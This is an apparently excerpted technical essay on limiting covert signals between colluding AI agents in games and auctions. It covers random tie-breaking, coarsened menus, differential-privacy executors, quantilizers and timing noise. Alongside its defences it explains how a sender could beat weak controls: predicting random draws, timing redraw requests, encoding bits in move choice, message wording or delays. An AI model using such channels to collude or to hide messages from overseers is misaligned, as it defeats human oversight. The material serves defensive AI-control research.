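Choosing at random can go wrong even with a margin of zero, as in a chess ending with king and queen against a lone king. Most moves keep the win, so an evaluator that scores positions only as won, drawn or lost rates them all equal. An executor that picks randomly among them may make no progress before one side can claim a draw under the fifty-move rule. Murdoch and Zieliński's strategy for securing a draw in Connect-4 has a similar weakness. It divides the board into pairs of squares, and whenever the opponent takes one square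 of a pair, the program takes the other or holds the upper one, depending on the type of pair. They give several ways of dividing the board. Any of them guarantees at least a draw if the program follows it throughout, but a program that switched between them from turn to turn would lose the guarantee.

The remedy is to choose at random among whole plans, meaning rules for how to respond to whatever the opponent does. The evaluator assigns a value to each plan, and the executor picks one at random from those nearly tied for best and follows it. In Connect-4, it would pick one division of the board at random and stick to it. The receiver may work out which plan is in use, but it learns only the result of the executor's random choice.

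This remedy is supported by reasoning rather than experiments, and it has two weak points. First, if the sender supplies the list of plans, it can choose the opening move by offering ten plans that all begin with that move. The plans must therefore come from the evaluator or another source outside the sender's control. Second, plans go out of date when the opponent does something unexpected. If the sender can request a new draw, it can send a message by choosing the turn on which to ask. It is safer for the executor to draw again only when the evaluator rates the current plan worse than the best alternative by more than a set margin.

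### Shrinking the menu

Randomizing takes the choice away from the sender, while *coarsening* lets the sender choose among fewer options, which can carry fewer bits. In the five-move position, an executor could treat A, B, C and D as a single option and always play A whenever the sender picks one of them. This removes the same 2 bits as the random draw, but an honest player loses no points, compared with 0.375 points under the draw.

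The drawback of coarsening is that it makes play predictable. An opponent who knows that A is coming can prepare for it, and in a game like poker, a player who always does the same thing with the same cards will soon lose money. Where predictability does no harm, coarsening is the simpler method.

An AI limited to a coarse menu of moves can still pass information through its choice if the menu has more than one item. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) let one AI choose among four equivalent summaries of a report. Its partner learned to infer from that choice a secret with four possible values, with 95 percent accuracy compared with 25 percent for guessing. In a related task where the sender wrote its own updates, accuracy fell from 98.8 percent to 27.5 percent when the researchers replaced every update with the same standard reply.

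### Coded bids for radio spectrum

The best-documented use of coarsening against hidden signals comes from the radio license auctions that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began holding in 1994. The FCC sold many licenses at once over many rounds, and bidding stayed open on all of them until a round passed without a new bid. After each round, the FCC published every bid and the bidder's name.

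Bidders could offer any whole number of dollars above a minimum. Bids often ran into the millions, so the last three digits hardly affected the price, but they could take 1,000 values, enough to carry almost 10 bits. Each of the 493 local markets had a number of up to three digits, so a bidder could identify any market in the country by adding at most $999 to a bid. Marshall and Marx (2009), in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion*, point out that these digits have no strategic value to bidders who are not colluding. The FCC's auction designers had not focused on collusion and did not foresee the problem.

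*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) examines an auction of 1,479 licenses in frequency blocks D, E and F, held between August 1996 and January 1997. In one example, two phone companies, USWest and McLeod, had been outbidding each other for several rounds over Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. USWest then bid $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had been the leading bidder since round 24. USWest used the last three digits to signal that it was bidding on Waterloo because McLeod was bidding on Rochester. McLeod had to pay $58,000 more than its earlier bid to get Waterloo back, and then bid for Rochester again. USWest responded by bidding $62,378 for Marshalltown, Iowa, another of McLeod's markets, and raising its bid for Rochester in the same round. McLeod made no further bid for Rochester, and USWest won the license.

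Cramton and Schwartz had a program search all 23,157 bids for apparent punishments, then checked the candidates by hand. They looked for bidders that had just lost the lead in one market to a rival and responded by bidding against that rival in a market where they had shown no recent interest. They identified 37 episodes. Six of the 153 registered bidders signaled regularly, either with coded digits or by punishing rivals without them. These six won 476 licenses, covering about 40 percent of the spectrum by population. In the D and E blocks they paid $2.50 per person covered, while the other bidders paid $4.34.

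Signaling can explain only part of that price gap. Sprint, which did not signal, paid $6.16 per person and raised the average for bidders who did not signal. After adjusting for Sprint and for market characteristics, Cramton and Schwartz estimated prices of $3.06 for signalers and $4.41 for the rest. In the F block, where competition was stronger, the two groups paid almost the same before adjustment. Prices were also not appreciably lower on the licenses that bidders won after a successful signal. The estimated loss on those licenses was between $12 million and $18 million, in an auction that raised more than $2 billion.

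Cramton and Schwartz suspect that the larger effect was indirect. Bidders would signal mainly where a rival was already pushing up the price, and elsewhere the threat of punishment alone could keep rivals away. This explanation fits the price gap but is hard to prove, because the six firms may have got good prices for other reasons. Cramton and Schwartz also acknowledge that the evidence of intent is circumstantial, since some bids may have ended in a market number by coincidence.

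### From free amounts to preset bids

In its 16th auction, the FCC responded by replacing freely typed bids with *click-box bidding*, in which bidders choose from a short list of preset amounts. The list typically had nine entries, starting at the minimum acceptable bid and rising in steps of roughly 10 percent. A choice among nine options can carry $\log_2 9$, or 3.2 bits, so the rule removed about two-thirds of the 10 bits that the digits had offered.

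Raising the price of those bits mattered more. If the minimum bid is $1 million, a bidder could previously add a three-digit code for less than $1,000. Under the new rule, the smallest possible increase over the minimum is $100,000, and a bidder who used all nine amounts equally often would bid 40 percent above the minimum on average. A bidder can still identify any market with three bids, since nine possible amounts for each bid give 729 combinations, but it could end up paying a lot for licenses it did not want.

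*Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) compares bidding before and after the change. The last auction in the comparison also hid the bidders' names until bidding closed.

| Auction | Amounts allowed | Bids above the minimum | Bidders raising their own leading bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| C block, 1995–96 | Any whole dollar amount | 48.7% | 2.04% |
| Auction 35, 2000–01 | Nine preset amounts | 1.1% | 0.23% |
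| Advanced Wireless Service, 2006 | Nine preset amounts | 1.5% | 0.08% |
| 700 MHz, 2008 | At most three preset amounts, names hidden | 0.03% | 0.77% |

When bidders could choose from nine amounts, they chose the lowest about 99 percent of the time. By the entropy formula, the amounts in the 2000–01 and 2006 auctions carried at most 0.12 and 0.16 bits per bid on average, far below the 3.2 bits possible with nine choices. Any messages in the amounts must have been rare.

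The comparison cannot show that the new rules caused the decline. The C block is the only auction in Bajari and Yeo's study that let bidders choose their own amounts, and the coded bids that Cramton and Schwartz documented came from a later auction. The C block also attracted 255 bidders, many of them small, and had no minimum opening bids. Some of the decline is also mechanical, because a short menu of bids leaves few ways to bid above the minimum. The share of bidders raising their own leading bids rose again in 2008 under the strictest rules, which doesn't fit a pattern of steadily cleaner bidding. Bajari and Yeo say that their method cannot test for collusion directly, and that bidders may have found less obvious ways to coordinate.

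The FCC has since gone further by specifying an ascending clock format for an auction of 200 licenses scheduled to open in June 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). In this format, the seller raises the price step by step, and bidders mainly indicate whether they still want the license at that price.

### Punishment without a code

Coarsening the amounts did not stop bidders from signaling through their choice of license. In the 1996–97 auction, NextWave outbid NorthCoast for Canton, Ohio. NorthCoast then bid $1,339,011 for Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, where NextWave had led for more than 100 rounds. NextWave bid more to retake Harrisburg and let NorthCoast have Canton. The "011" meant nothing, since NorthCoast ended many of its bids that way. NextWave could tell the bid's purpose from its timing and from NorthCoast's choice of a license that NextWave wanted.

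The code seems to have added little. Cramton and Schwartz found 37 episodes, of which 23 used coded digits and 14 did not. Twelve of the episodes with coded digits succeeded, as did 7 of those without. These numbers are small, and the search was more likely to miss punishments without a code. AT&T used a code early in the auction and later punished rivals without using one. Cramton and Schwartz suggest that a company of its size had much to lose by attracting the FCC's attention.

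The same tactic appeared after click-box bidding had made codes impossible. In the 2006 auction, Cavalier Wireless bid for Hawaii, where T-Mobile had been leading since round 55. In round 117, T-Mobile reclaimed Hawaii and made its only bid for Columbia, Missouri, which Cavalier had held since round 62. Cavalier took Columbia back in the next round and never bid for Hawaii again.

A coded message works only if both sides know the code, but a punishment costs the rival money even if nobody has agreed on what it means. Random tie-breaking could have removed coded messages at almost no cost, because bids that differ by a few hundred dollars in a million are near-ties, and an executor could have drawn the last three digits at random. A punishing bid, for a license that the bidder doesn't want, belongs to a worse class of moves, which the lenient rule allows at a cost. That cost may be low in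 practice, because the punisher expects the rival to take the license back.

Hiding bidders' names targets retaliation more directly, since a bidder who can't tell who displaced it doesn't know whom to punish. Between the 2006 and 2008 auctions, apparent retaliations fell from 38 to 17 by Bajari and Yeo's strictest definition, even though bidders placed more than twice as many bids in 2008. By their loosest definition, retaliations fell only from 317 to 275. This remedy can't be used in a contest between two AIs, because each already knows whose moves it is seeing.

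## Selecting moves under a proven limit on leakage

With trembles or random tie-breaking, an overseer picks a procedure and then calculates how many bits it still leaks. An overseer can instead start by setting a *leakage bound* (a proven upper limit on the bits about a hidden message that executed moves can reveal) and then build an executor that satisfies it. Most of the mathematics comes from research on publishing facts about people without revealing anyone's secrets.

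### The AI's submission as the secret

Differential privacy is a standard for releasing statistics about a group while revealing very little about any one member. In *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues consider a trusted server that holds a database and adds random noise to each answer before releasing it. They scale the noise to the question's *sensitivity*, or how much one person's record can change the answer. An outsider then sees much the same answers whether or not a particular person is in the database.

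A local version of differential privacy also protects people who don't trust the server, because each person adds noise to their data before sharing it. *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2014) traces it to *randomized response*, a survey method that Warner proposed in 1965. Suppose each respondent to an embarrassing yes-or-no question tells the truth with probability 3/4 and lies otherwise. A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no. The response is therefore some evidence of the true answer, but every respondent can plausibly claim to have lied.

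An executor can treat the AI's submission as the true answer and the executed move as the public one. Let $K(a\mid s)$ be the probability that the executor plays move $a$ when the AI submits $s$. The executor is $\varepsilon$-private if

$$K(a\mid s)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,K(a\mid s')$$

for every move $a$ and every pair of submissions $s$ and $s'$. The overseer chooses $\varepsilon$, which is a different quantity from the tremble rate, although both usually go by the same letter. At $\varepsilon=0$ the submission has no effect on the move. At $\varepsilon=1$ the AI can make a move at most 2.72 times as likely by asking for it. In the survey example $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 3, so $\varepsilon$ is about 1.1.

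The submission must include everything the AI can pass to the executor. If the executor reacts differently when the AI resigns, stays silent or sends an illegal move, each of those counts as a submission and must satisfy the same inequality. The overseer doesn't need to know anything about the code. The limit holds even if the sender and receiver share a secret key, as long as the executor's random draws are independent of that key.

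### From a ratio to a number of bits

A few lines of algebra turn the ratio into a leakage bound. Let $M$ be the hidden message, $S$ the submission and $A$ the executed move. For a particular message $m$, the probability of move $a$ is an average of $K(a\mid s)$ over the submissions the sender might make:

$$P(a\mid m)=\sum_s P(s\mid m)\,K(a\mid s).$$

The overall probability $P(a)$ is also an average of the same numbers, with different weights. Since the numbers all lie within a factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ of one another, the two averages do too, and

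$$\log_2\frac{P(a\mid m)}{P(a)}\le \varepsilon\log_2 e .$$

Mutual information is the average of the left-hand side over messages and moves. It follows that $I(M;A)\le\varepsilon\log_2 e$, or about $1.44\,\varepsilon$ bits per move.

This bound is loose, because it allows every move to shift the odds as far as the rule permits. Asoodeh and Zhang (2022), in *Contraction of Locally Differentially Private Mechanisms*, proved a sharper result, which implies that an $\varepsilon$-private rule passes on at most a fixed fraction of the information that enters it:

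$$I(M;A)\le\left(\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\right)^{2} I(M;S).$$

The theorem requires that the executor satisfy the privacy inequality without exception and that the message reach the move only through the submission. At $\varepsilon=1$ the fraction is 0.21, so a sender that puts 2 bits into each submission gets at most 0.43 bits into the move. The earlier paper *Local Differential Privacy Is Equivalent to Contraction of E_γ-Divergence* (Asoodeh, Aliakbarpour and Calmon, 2021) gives the fraction $1-e^{-\varepsilon}$, which is 0.63 at the same $\varepsilon$. No fraction smaller than Asoodeh and Zhang's holds for every private rule, because randomized response between two options attains theirs when the incoming signal is weak.

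When submissions carry a lot of information, a different limit is tighter. Kairouz and colleagues proved that, for small $\varepsilon$, leakage grows with the square of $\varepsilon$, with a leading term of at most $\varepsilon^2/8$ in natural-logarithm units, or $0.18\,\varepsilon^2$ bits. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality about bounded random quantities, extends this limit to every $\varepsilon$, so halving $\varepsilon$ cuts the limit to a quarter. When the receiver sees a move, its belief in each possible submission changes by the factor $K(a\mid s)/P(a)$. The logarithms of these factors lie in an interval of width $\varepsilon$, so the lemma caps their average at $\varepsilon^2/8$.

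The table compares the three limits with the calculated leakage of randomized response, for a sender choosing among four submissions.

| $\varepsilon$ | Simple limit, bits | Contraction limit, bits | Hoeffding limit, bits | Randomized response, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1.44 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 2.89 | 1.16 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 4.33 | 1.64 | 1.62 | 1.24 |

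The contraction limit is still tighter when each submission carries little information. At $\varepsilon=1$, it is lower than Hoeffding's when a submission carries less than about 0.84 bits.

### Adding up over a game

The limits for single moves add. By the chain rule of information theory, the information in a whole game about the message is the sum of what each executed move reveals to somebody who has seen everything before it:

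$$I(M;A_1,\dots,A_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(M;A_i\mid\text{the game so far}).$$

The receiver's own moves add nothing to the leakage, because they depend on the message only through executed moves the receiver has already seen. The leakage from each executed move stays within the single-move limit, provided that the executor makes a fresh random draw every time. The bound holds even if the sender adapts to the position and to the executor's changes to its moves. For 40 moves at $\varepsilon=1$, the simple limit allows 58 bits and the Hoeffding limit allows 7.2 bits.

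The limits for individual moves must be added, because the contraction factor cannot be applied just once to a whole game. Asoodeh and Zhang extend their factor to sequences using a theorem about independent inputs, but a sender's submissions are not independent, since they may all carry the same message. Suppose a sender repeats a single bit over 11 moves, each a choice between two options under randomized response at $\varepsilon=1$. Each copy arrives intact 73 percent of the time, and a receiver that takes the majority reads the bit correctly 95 percent of the time. Applying the factor once to the whole sequence would suggest that only 0.21 bits could get through.

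### Randomized response over four good moves

With $k$ moves to choose from, randomized response plays the intended move with probability

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{k-1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and each of the others with probability $1/(k-1+e^{\varepsilon})$. Consider again the position whose good moves A, B, C and D win with probability 0.52, 0.52, 0.515 and 0.51. At $\varepsilon=1$ the intended move survives with probability 0.475, and each alternative appears with probability 0.175. The executed move has an entropy of 1.83 bits for anyone who knows the submission, compared with 2 bits for anyone who doesn't, so about 0.17 bits remain. An honest player that always intends A loses

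$$0.175\times(0+0.005+0.010)=0.0026,$$

or about a quarter of a percentage point.

This is the same mechanism as the trembling executor. Keeping the intended move 47.5 percent of the time corresponds to a tremble rate of 70 percent over the four good moves. A tremble rate of 20 percent makes a move 17 times as likely when the AI asks for it as when the AI asks for another, so $\varepsilon$ is 2.8. Privacy researchers would usually consider that weak protection, which is consistent with the 1.15 bits that still get through at that rate.

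For a single move, the receiver's chance of guessing correctly may be a more informative measure of leakage than the number of bits. Diaz, Sankar and Kairouz (2018), in *On the Contractivity of Privacy Mechanisms*, calculated how much randomized response shrinks the *total variation distance* between two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. Randomized response multiplies this distance by exactly $(e^{\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}+k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of possible moves. This factor is 0.30 for four moves at $\varepsilon=1$. A receiver who starts with even odds between "ally" and "stranger" and sees one move can then guess correctly at most 65 percent of the time.

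A low leakage limit gives the AI little influence over which move is played. To keep total leakage under one bit in a 40-move game with four good moves on every turn, the overseer would need an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.4. The executor would then play the AI's intended move 33 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent if it chose uniformly at random among the four.

### Moves that can never be ruled out

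Under differential privacy, if one submission can lead to a move, every submission must sometimes lead to it. Otherwise, the ratio of the move's probabilities under two different submissions could be infinite. An overseer who wants the AI to be able to play a surprising sacrifice must therefore accept that the executor will occasionally play it when the AI submitted something else. In the position with five legal moves, randomized response over all five at $\varepsilon=1$ would play the blunder E 15 percent of the time when an honest AI submitted a different move, and the AI's chance of winning would drop by 2.0 percentage points.

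A rule with an infinite ratio can still leak little. Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues (2026), in *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy*, give the example of a rule with four inputs and four outputs, in which each input excludes one output and makes the other three equally likely. In a contest, this would be an executor that lets the AI veto one of four moves and draws at random from the rest. No finite $\varepsilon$ describes this executor or one that plays every submission unchanged, but the veto can carry at most $\log_2 4-\log_2 3=0.415$ bits, compared with 2 bits for a free choice. Grosse and colleagues prove contraction factors for such rules, and their theorem gives a factor of 1/3 for this one.

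A common relaxation of the standard allows a small exception, $\delta$:

$$K(B\mid s)\le e^{\varepsilon}K(B\mid s')+\delta$$

for every set $B$ of moves. Nuradha, George and Hirche (2026), in *Information Contraction under (ε, δ)-Differentially Private Mechanisms*, proved that total variation distance then shrinks by at least the factor $(e^{\varepsilon}-1+2\delta)/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$. Mutual information shrinks at least as much. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, at most 47 percent of the incoming information survives, where the 2021 result by Asoodeh, Aliakbarpour and Calmon would allow 64 percent. But the exception permits a rule that gives the submission away completely one time in a hundred. Over a thousand moves, around ten would pass in plain sight, and a sender could repeat a short message until one did.

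### Scoring moves instead of replacing them

Randomized response ignores how good the alternatives are. Adding noise works for a number, since a slightly wrong average is still useful, but a chess move one square away from the right one may lose the queen. Ligett (2016), in *Exponential Mechanism, Private Data Release*, a set of lecture slides, uses this kind of problem to motivate the *exponential mechanism*, which McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, introduced in 2007. It gives every option a score and draws better options more often:

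$$K(a\mid s)\propto\exp\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\,u(s,a)}{2\Delta}\right).$$

Here $u(s,a)$ is the score of move $a$ given submission $s$, and the sensitivity $\Delta$ is the most that changing the submission can alter any move's score. Such a change multiplies a move's weight by at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$ and changes the total weight by at most the same factor. Together, these effects change the move's probability by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, which is why the formula contains a 2.

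The requirements of the sensitivity condition depend on where the scores come from. If the scores come only from an independent evaluator, the AI's submission doesn't affect them, so $\Delta$ is zero and no information leaks. The executor can then favor good moves as strongly as the overseer likes, but it no longer uses the AI's input.

The executor can take some account of the intended move by adding a fixed bonus to the evaluator's value for it. The sensitivity then equals the bonus. At $\varepsilon=1$, submitting a move multiplies its weight by $e^{1/2}$, or 1.65, however steeply the weights fall as the evaluator's values fall. Suppose a move's weight falls by a factor of $e$ for every two percentage points of lost value. An honest AI that asks for A in the five-move position then loses 0.25 percentage points, an eighth of the loss under randomized response over all five moves. The executor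 plays E only about once in 1,600 turns. But if the evaluator is wrong and E is a brilliant sacrifice, asking for E only doubles that chance.

The AI could instead submit its own estimate of every move's chance of winning. Since it could report anything from 0 to 1, the sensitivity would be 1, and at $\varepsilon=1$ the executor would draw almost evenly from all five moves. Even an AI that reported the true values would lose 2.6 percentage points. If the executor limits each estimate to within one percentage point of the evaluator's, the sensitivity falls to 0.02 and the loss to 0.49 points. The AI's estimates can then change the order of moves that the evaluator scores similarly, but not of moves whose scores are far apart.

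### Staying close to a public policy

Another way to limit leakage compares play with an *anchor policy*, a publicly known probability distribution over moves. The anchor might be a random draw from the near-tie set, or the move probabilities of a chess program that everyone can inspect. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution $P$ departs from an anchor $Q$:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

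It is zero only if the two are identical, and infinite if $P$ ever plays a move that $Q$ never does.

Let $P_m$ be the distribution of executed moves when the message is $m$, and $\bar P$ the average of these over all messages. Mutual information is the average divergence of $P_m$ from $\bar P$, an identity that *On Local Mutual-Information Privacy* (2024) uses as the starting point for its own bounds. Writing $P_m/Q$ as $(P_m/\bar P)\times(\bar P/Q)$ and taking averages gives

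$$\text{average of } D(P_m\|Q)=I(M;A)+D(\bar P\|Q).$$

The last term can't be negative, so leakage is at most the average KL divergence between message-dependent play and the anchor. This bound holds for any anchor the overseer picks that does not depend on the message.

An overseer can't observe what the AI would have played if it had a different message to send, so the executor has to cap the divergence from the anchor on every turn. The AI submits a probability for each move, and the executor computes the divergence. If the divergence is four times the cap, the executor mixes one part of the AI's distribution with three parts of the anchor, which always brings the divergence within the cap. The executor then draws the move itself, because an AI that made the draw could choose the move it wanted.

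The term $D(\bar P\|Q)$ counts departures from the anchor toward the limit even when they have nothing to do with any message. If the anchor draws uniformly from four moves, an honest AI that always plays A uses up 2 bits per turn and leaks none. A stronger anchor reduces this term because a good player departs from it less.

### Bits in a quantilizer

A *quantilizer* stays near an anchor distribution by ranking the possible actions and sampling from the best fraction $q$ of that distribution, instead of taking the single best action. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, she was concerned that an AI pursuing a goal as hard as it can may do damage that is not mentioned in the goal. She did not propose it to prevent covert signaling.

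The leakage bound follows directly. Inside the chosen fraction, a quantilizer multiplies each move's anchor probability by $1/q$, and it never plays anything outside. The logarithm in the KL divergence is then $\log_2(1/q)$ for every move it can play, so

$$I(M;A)\le\log_2\frac1q .$$

When the AI ranks the moves, sampling from the top tenth can leak up to 3.3 bits per move, from the top half up to 1 bit, and from the top nine-tenths up to 0.15 bits. If an independent evaluator ranks them instead, nothing leaks, whatever fraction $q$ is sampled.

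A sender can reach the limit. If the anchor gives four moves equal probability and $q=1/2$, the sender ranks either A and B or C and D on top, and the receiver learns one bit from which pair the chosen move belongs to. With $q=3/4$, the quantilizer is the same as the veto rule, and the bound is again 0.415 bits. The table compares calculated results for each design, assuming the four good moves and an honest AI that prefers A and then B.

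| Rule | Most bits per move | Cost to an honest player, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Random tie-breaking | 0 | 0.375 |
| Randomized response, $\varepsilon=1$ | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Quantilizer, top three-quarters | 0.415 | 0.17 |
| Quantilizer, top half | 1 | 0 |
| Tremble rate of 20 percent | 1.15 | 0.075 |
| Free choice | 2 | 0 |

The top-half quantilizer does better than the 20 percent tremble on both measures, but only because A and B are exactly tied. If B were as weak as D, an honest player would lose a quarter of a percentage point with the quantilizer, twice as much as with the tremble.

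### Judgment and messages share one channel

All these rules limit the AI's influence on the move, but an overseer wants a strong AI to have influence. McSherry and Talwar counted limited influence as a benefit, because participants who can barely affect an outcome have little reason to lie about their preferences. In a contest it is a drawback, because an AI that has found a winning move can help only by making that move more likely, which is also how a sender transmits a message. The submitted move doesn't show whether insight or a codebook produced it, so the executor has to limit both.

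Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression, makes the conflict exact. Let $J$ stand for what the AI knows about the position and the evaluator doesn't, and let $d(j,a)$ be the winning chance lost by playing $a$ when the AI's knowledge is $j$. The *rate-distortion function* is the least information about $J$ that the executed move must carry to keep the average loss at or below $L$:

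$$R(L)=\min_{P(a\mid j)} I(J;A)\quad\text{such that the average of } d(J,A)\le L .$$

If an executor allows an honest AI to achieve an average loss of $L$, the executed moves carry at least $R(L)$ bits about the AI's knowledge, so the executor's capacity is at least $R(L)$. Over many moves, a dishonest AI can use all of that capacity to send a message. Therefore, no executor that sees only the submission can guarantee both a loss of $L$ for an honest AI and leakage below $R(L)$.

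For example, suppose one of four moves wins four percentage points more often than the others, and only the AI knows which. Each move is equally likely to be the best. A blind draw misses the best move three times in four, which lowers the win rate by 3 percentage points on average. The table shows the calculated minimum leakage for smaller losses.

| Chance of playing the AI's move | Average loss, in percentage points | Least possible capacity, bits per move |
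|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.0 | 0 |
| 47.5% | 2.1 | 0.17 |
| 62.5% | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| 85% | 0.6 | 1.15 |
| 100% | 0 | 2 |

Randomized response meets the minimum in every row, so no executor can do better for this kind of knowledge. The first fraction of a bit also recovers the most value per bit. An executor that allows 0.17 bits of leakage, less than a tenth of the full 2, recovers 30 percent of the value of the AI's judgment.

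### Why the best compromise is exponential

Asoodeh and Zhang remark that rate-distortion functions are notoriously hard to compute, but the shape of the solution is easy to derive. By the anchor identity, $I(J;A)$ is the smallest average divergence from any anchor $Q$, and the smallest value occurs when $Q$ equals average play. The overseer can therefore hold $Q$ fixed at first and put a price $\beta$ on each unit of loss. For each $j$, the task is to choose the distribution $P_j$ that minimizes

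$$D(P_j\|Q)+\beta\sum_a P_j(a)\,d(j,a),$$

with natural logarithms in the divergence. Now define

$$P_j^{*}(a)=\frac{Q(a)\,e^{-\beta d(j,a)}}{Z_j},\qquad Z_j=\sum_a Q(a)\,e^{-\beta d(j,a)} .$$

Substituting this definition turns the quantity to be minimized into

$$D(P_j\|P_j^{*})-\ln Z_j .$$

$Z_j$ does not depend on the overseer's choice of $P_j$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $P_j=P_j^{*}$. The best rule is therefore $P_j^{*}$, which shrinks the anchor's probability for each move exponentially with the move's loss. Adjusting $Q$ until it matches average play completes the solution and leaves the form of this rule unchanged.

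This is the exponential mechanism again, with loss as a negative score and $\beta$ in place of $\varepsilon/2\Delta$. Raising $\beta$ gives the AI's judgment more weight and lets more bits through, and setting it to zero gives back the anchor.

The formula also shows that the best executor depends on what kind of knowledge the AI has. Suppose that three of the four moves are equally good and the fourth is a trap that only the AI can see. As the weight on losses rises, the exponential rule approaches the veto, which always avoids the trap and can carry at most 0.415 bits. An overseer who expects the AI to catch mistakes can therefore limit leakage much more tightly than one who relies on it to find the single best move.

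Because leakage adds over moves, an overseer can also divide the permitted leakage unevenly. Suppose the limit is 10 bits for a 40-move game, and the four-point secret arises in only five positions. If the limit is spread evenly, each move can leak a quarter of a bit, and the AI's judgment recovers about 5.5 percentage points in total over the five positions. If the executor instead gives the AI a free choice in those five positions and picks at random elsewhere, the AI's judgment recovers all 15 points within the same limit. The evaluator must be able to recognize these positions, since a sender that decides when to take control can signal through the timing. However, the free choices let the AI send 10 bits without error in just five moves, which suits a sender with a short message.

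An overseer who can check the AI's reasoning may avoid part of the conflict. If the AI supplies a line of play that proves a move wins, the evaluator can verify it and raise that move's value, and the executor then plays the move based on the evaluator's value. The receiver never sees the proof. The sender's only remaining choice is whether to supply the proof, and withholding it to send a bit means giving up a win.

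## Who draws the random move and what is recorded

A proof that a rule leaks at most 0.17 bits per move holds only if the executor follows the rule exactly. The AI must be unable to predict or influence the executor's random numbers, and the opponent must see only what the executor shows of the AI's turn. Designers of secure computers faced similar problems decades ago.

### Random numbers the AI cannot foresee

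With a tremble rate of 20 percent over four equally good moves, the sender can get 1.15 bits per move through. If it knows the whole sequence of draws in advance, it can send 1.60 bits per move, as much as if the receiver could spot every random move. The sender prepares many move sequences for each message, then uses one that already agrees with the moves the executor will force. Engineers use the same method to store data in memory chips with faulty cells.

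Small programming choices can do more damage if the AI can predict the random numbers. An executor could number the four moves 0 to 3, add a random number to the number of the submitted move, and wrap around after 3. If the AI can't predict the random number, this works as well as drawing a move directly. If it can, it can subtract the number beforehand and get any move it wants, which restores the full 2 bits. A direct draw that ignores which of the four moves the AI submitted avoids this weakness. The executor should also draw exactly once per turn. If illegal submissions triggered extra draws, an AI that can predict the generator could keep submitting illegal moves until the next number was one it wanted.

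The random number generator needs hardware separate from the AI's. Evtyushkin and Ponomarev, in *Covert Channels through Random Number Generator*, showed that two programs sharing a processor's random number module can use it to pass messages, even from different cores. An executor that shares a machine with the AI could therefore open a new covert channel while closing the one in the moves.

The two sides' executors must not share random numbers either. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes bidders that hold the same secret key and apply it to public information about each auction round. Each bidder computes the same random-looking number, so their bids rise and fall together although they exchange no messages. If two bids are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, the higher one averages 2/3 when they are independent and only 1/2 when they always match.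 Two executors that took their random numbers from the same public source could accidentally correlate the two sides' moves in the same way.

### Blurred clocks and exact amounts

The timing of a move can carry more information than the move itself. If a player has a minute to move and the opponent can read the delay to the nearest second, the delay can carry $\log_2 60 \approx 5.9$ bits, about three times as much as a free choice among four moves. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists timing and bid amounts among the actions in which AI agents could hide signals.

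In the early 1990s, engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation dealt with a faster version of this problem in a secure operating system for VAX computers. One program could flood the shared connection to memory to send a 1, or leave it idle to send a 0. A second program timed its own memory requests to read the bits. Hu (1992) described a defense called *fuzzy time*, which adds noise to every clock a program can read. The system holds back events such as timer signals and completed disk reads, then delivers them at random intervals.

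Gray examined the results of fuzzy time in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*. Before the change, programs could send more than 1,000 bits per second. With clock ticks averaging 20 milliseconds apart, the receiving program got about 50 readings per second instead of 1,000, and the developers' test attack sent fewer than 10 bits per second. Fuzzy time used 5 to 6 percent of processor time in benchmarks, but nobody had measured how much it delayed responses.

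The test attack shows that programs could send at least that much, but a cleverer attack might have sent more. *Modelling a Fuzzy Time System* (Trostle, 1993) uses a mathematical model of the system to predict a channel of roughly 50 bits per second. That would still be a reduction of about 95 percent, but it is at least five times the rate the developers measured. Similarly, an overseer who tests an executor with a homemade code can't rule out that a better code would send more.

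Gray proposed an alternative that is easier to analyze. Every 10 milliseconds, a random bit determines whether programs compete for the memory connection as usual or each get a fixed time slot. Fixed slots carry no signal, so the covert channel's capacity falls almost in proportion to how often the system uses them, from just under 700 bits per second if it never does to zero if it always does. Each program's maximum memory traffic also falls in proportion.

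In a turn-based contest, releasing every move after the same fixed interval is simpler than randomizing the timing. The executor then needs a default move for turns when the AI misses the deadline, because a visible overrun would be a signal. In fast trading or a real-time video game, waiting does more harm, so an overseer may have to settle for randomized timing and accept that some information still leaks.

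The executor should also write the public record of each move itself, using only the identity of the move. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta et al., 2026) tested this approach with messages. A small language model read incident reports and told a receiver which of 16 routes to use. A dishonest version drew up to 16 candidate messages and sent the first that encoded a private yes-or-no fact. Anyone with the public decoder could read the fact in all 8,192 test rounds, yet routing accuracy was 98.6 percent, against 98.9 percent for the honest version. Reducing each message to the name of its route left the receiver's decisions unchanged and let through at most 0.028 bits about the fact, even if the two sides shared a key. The sender could then signal only by naming a wrong route.

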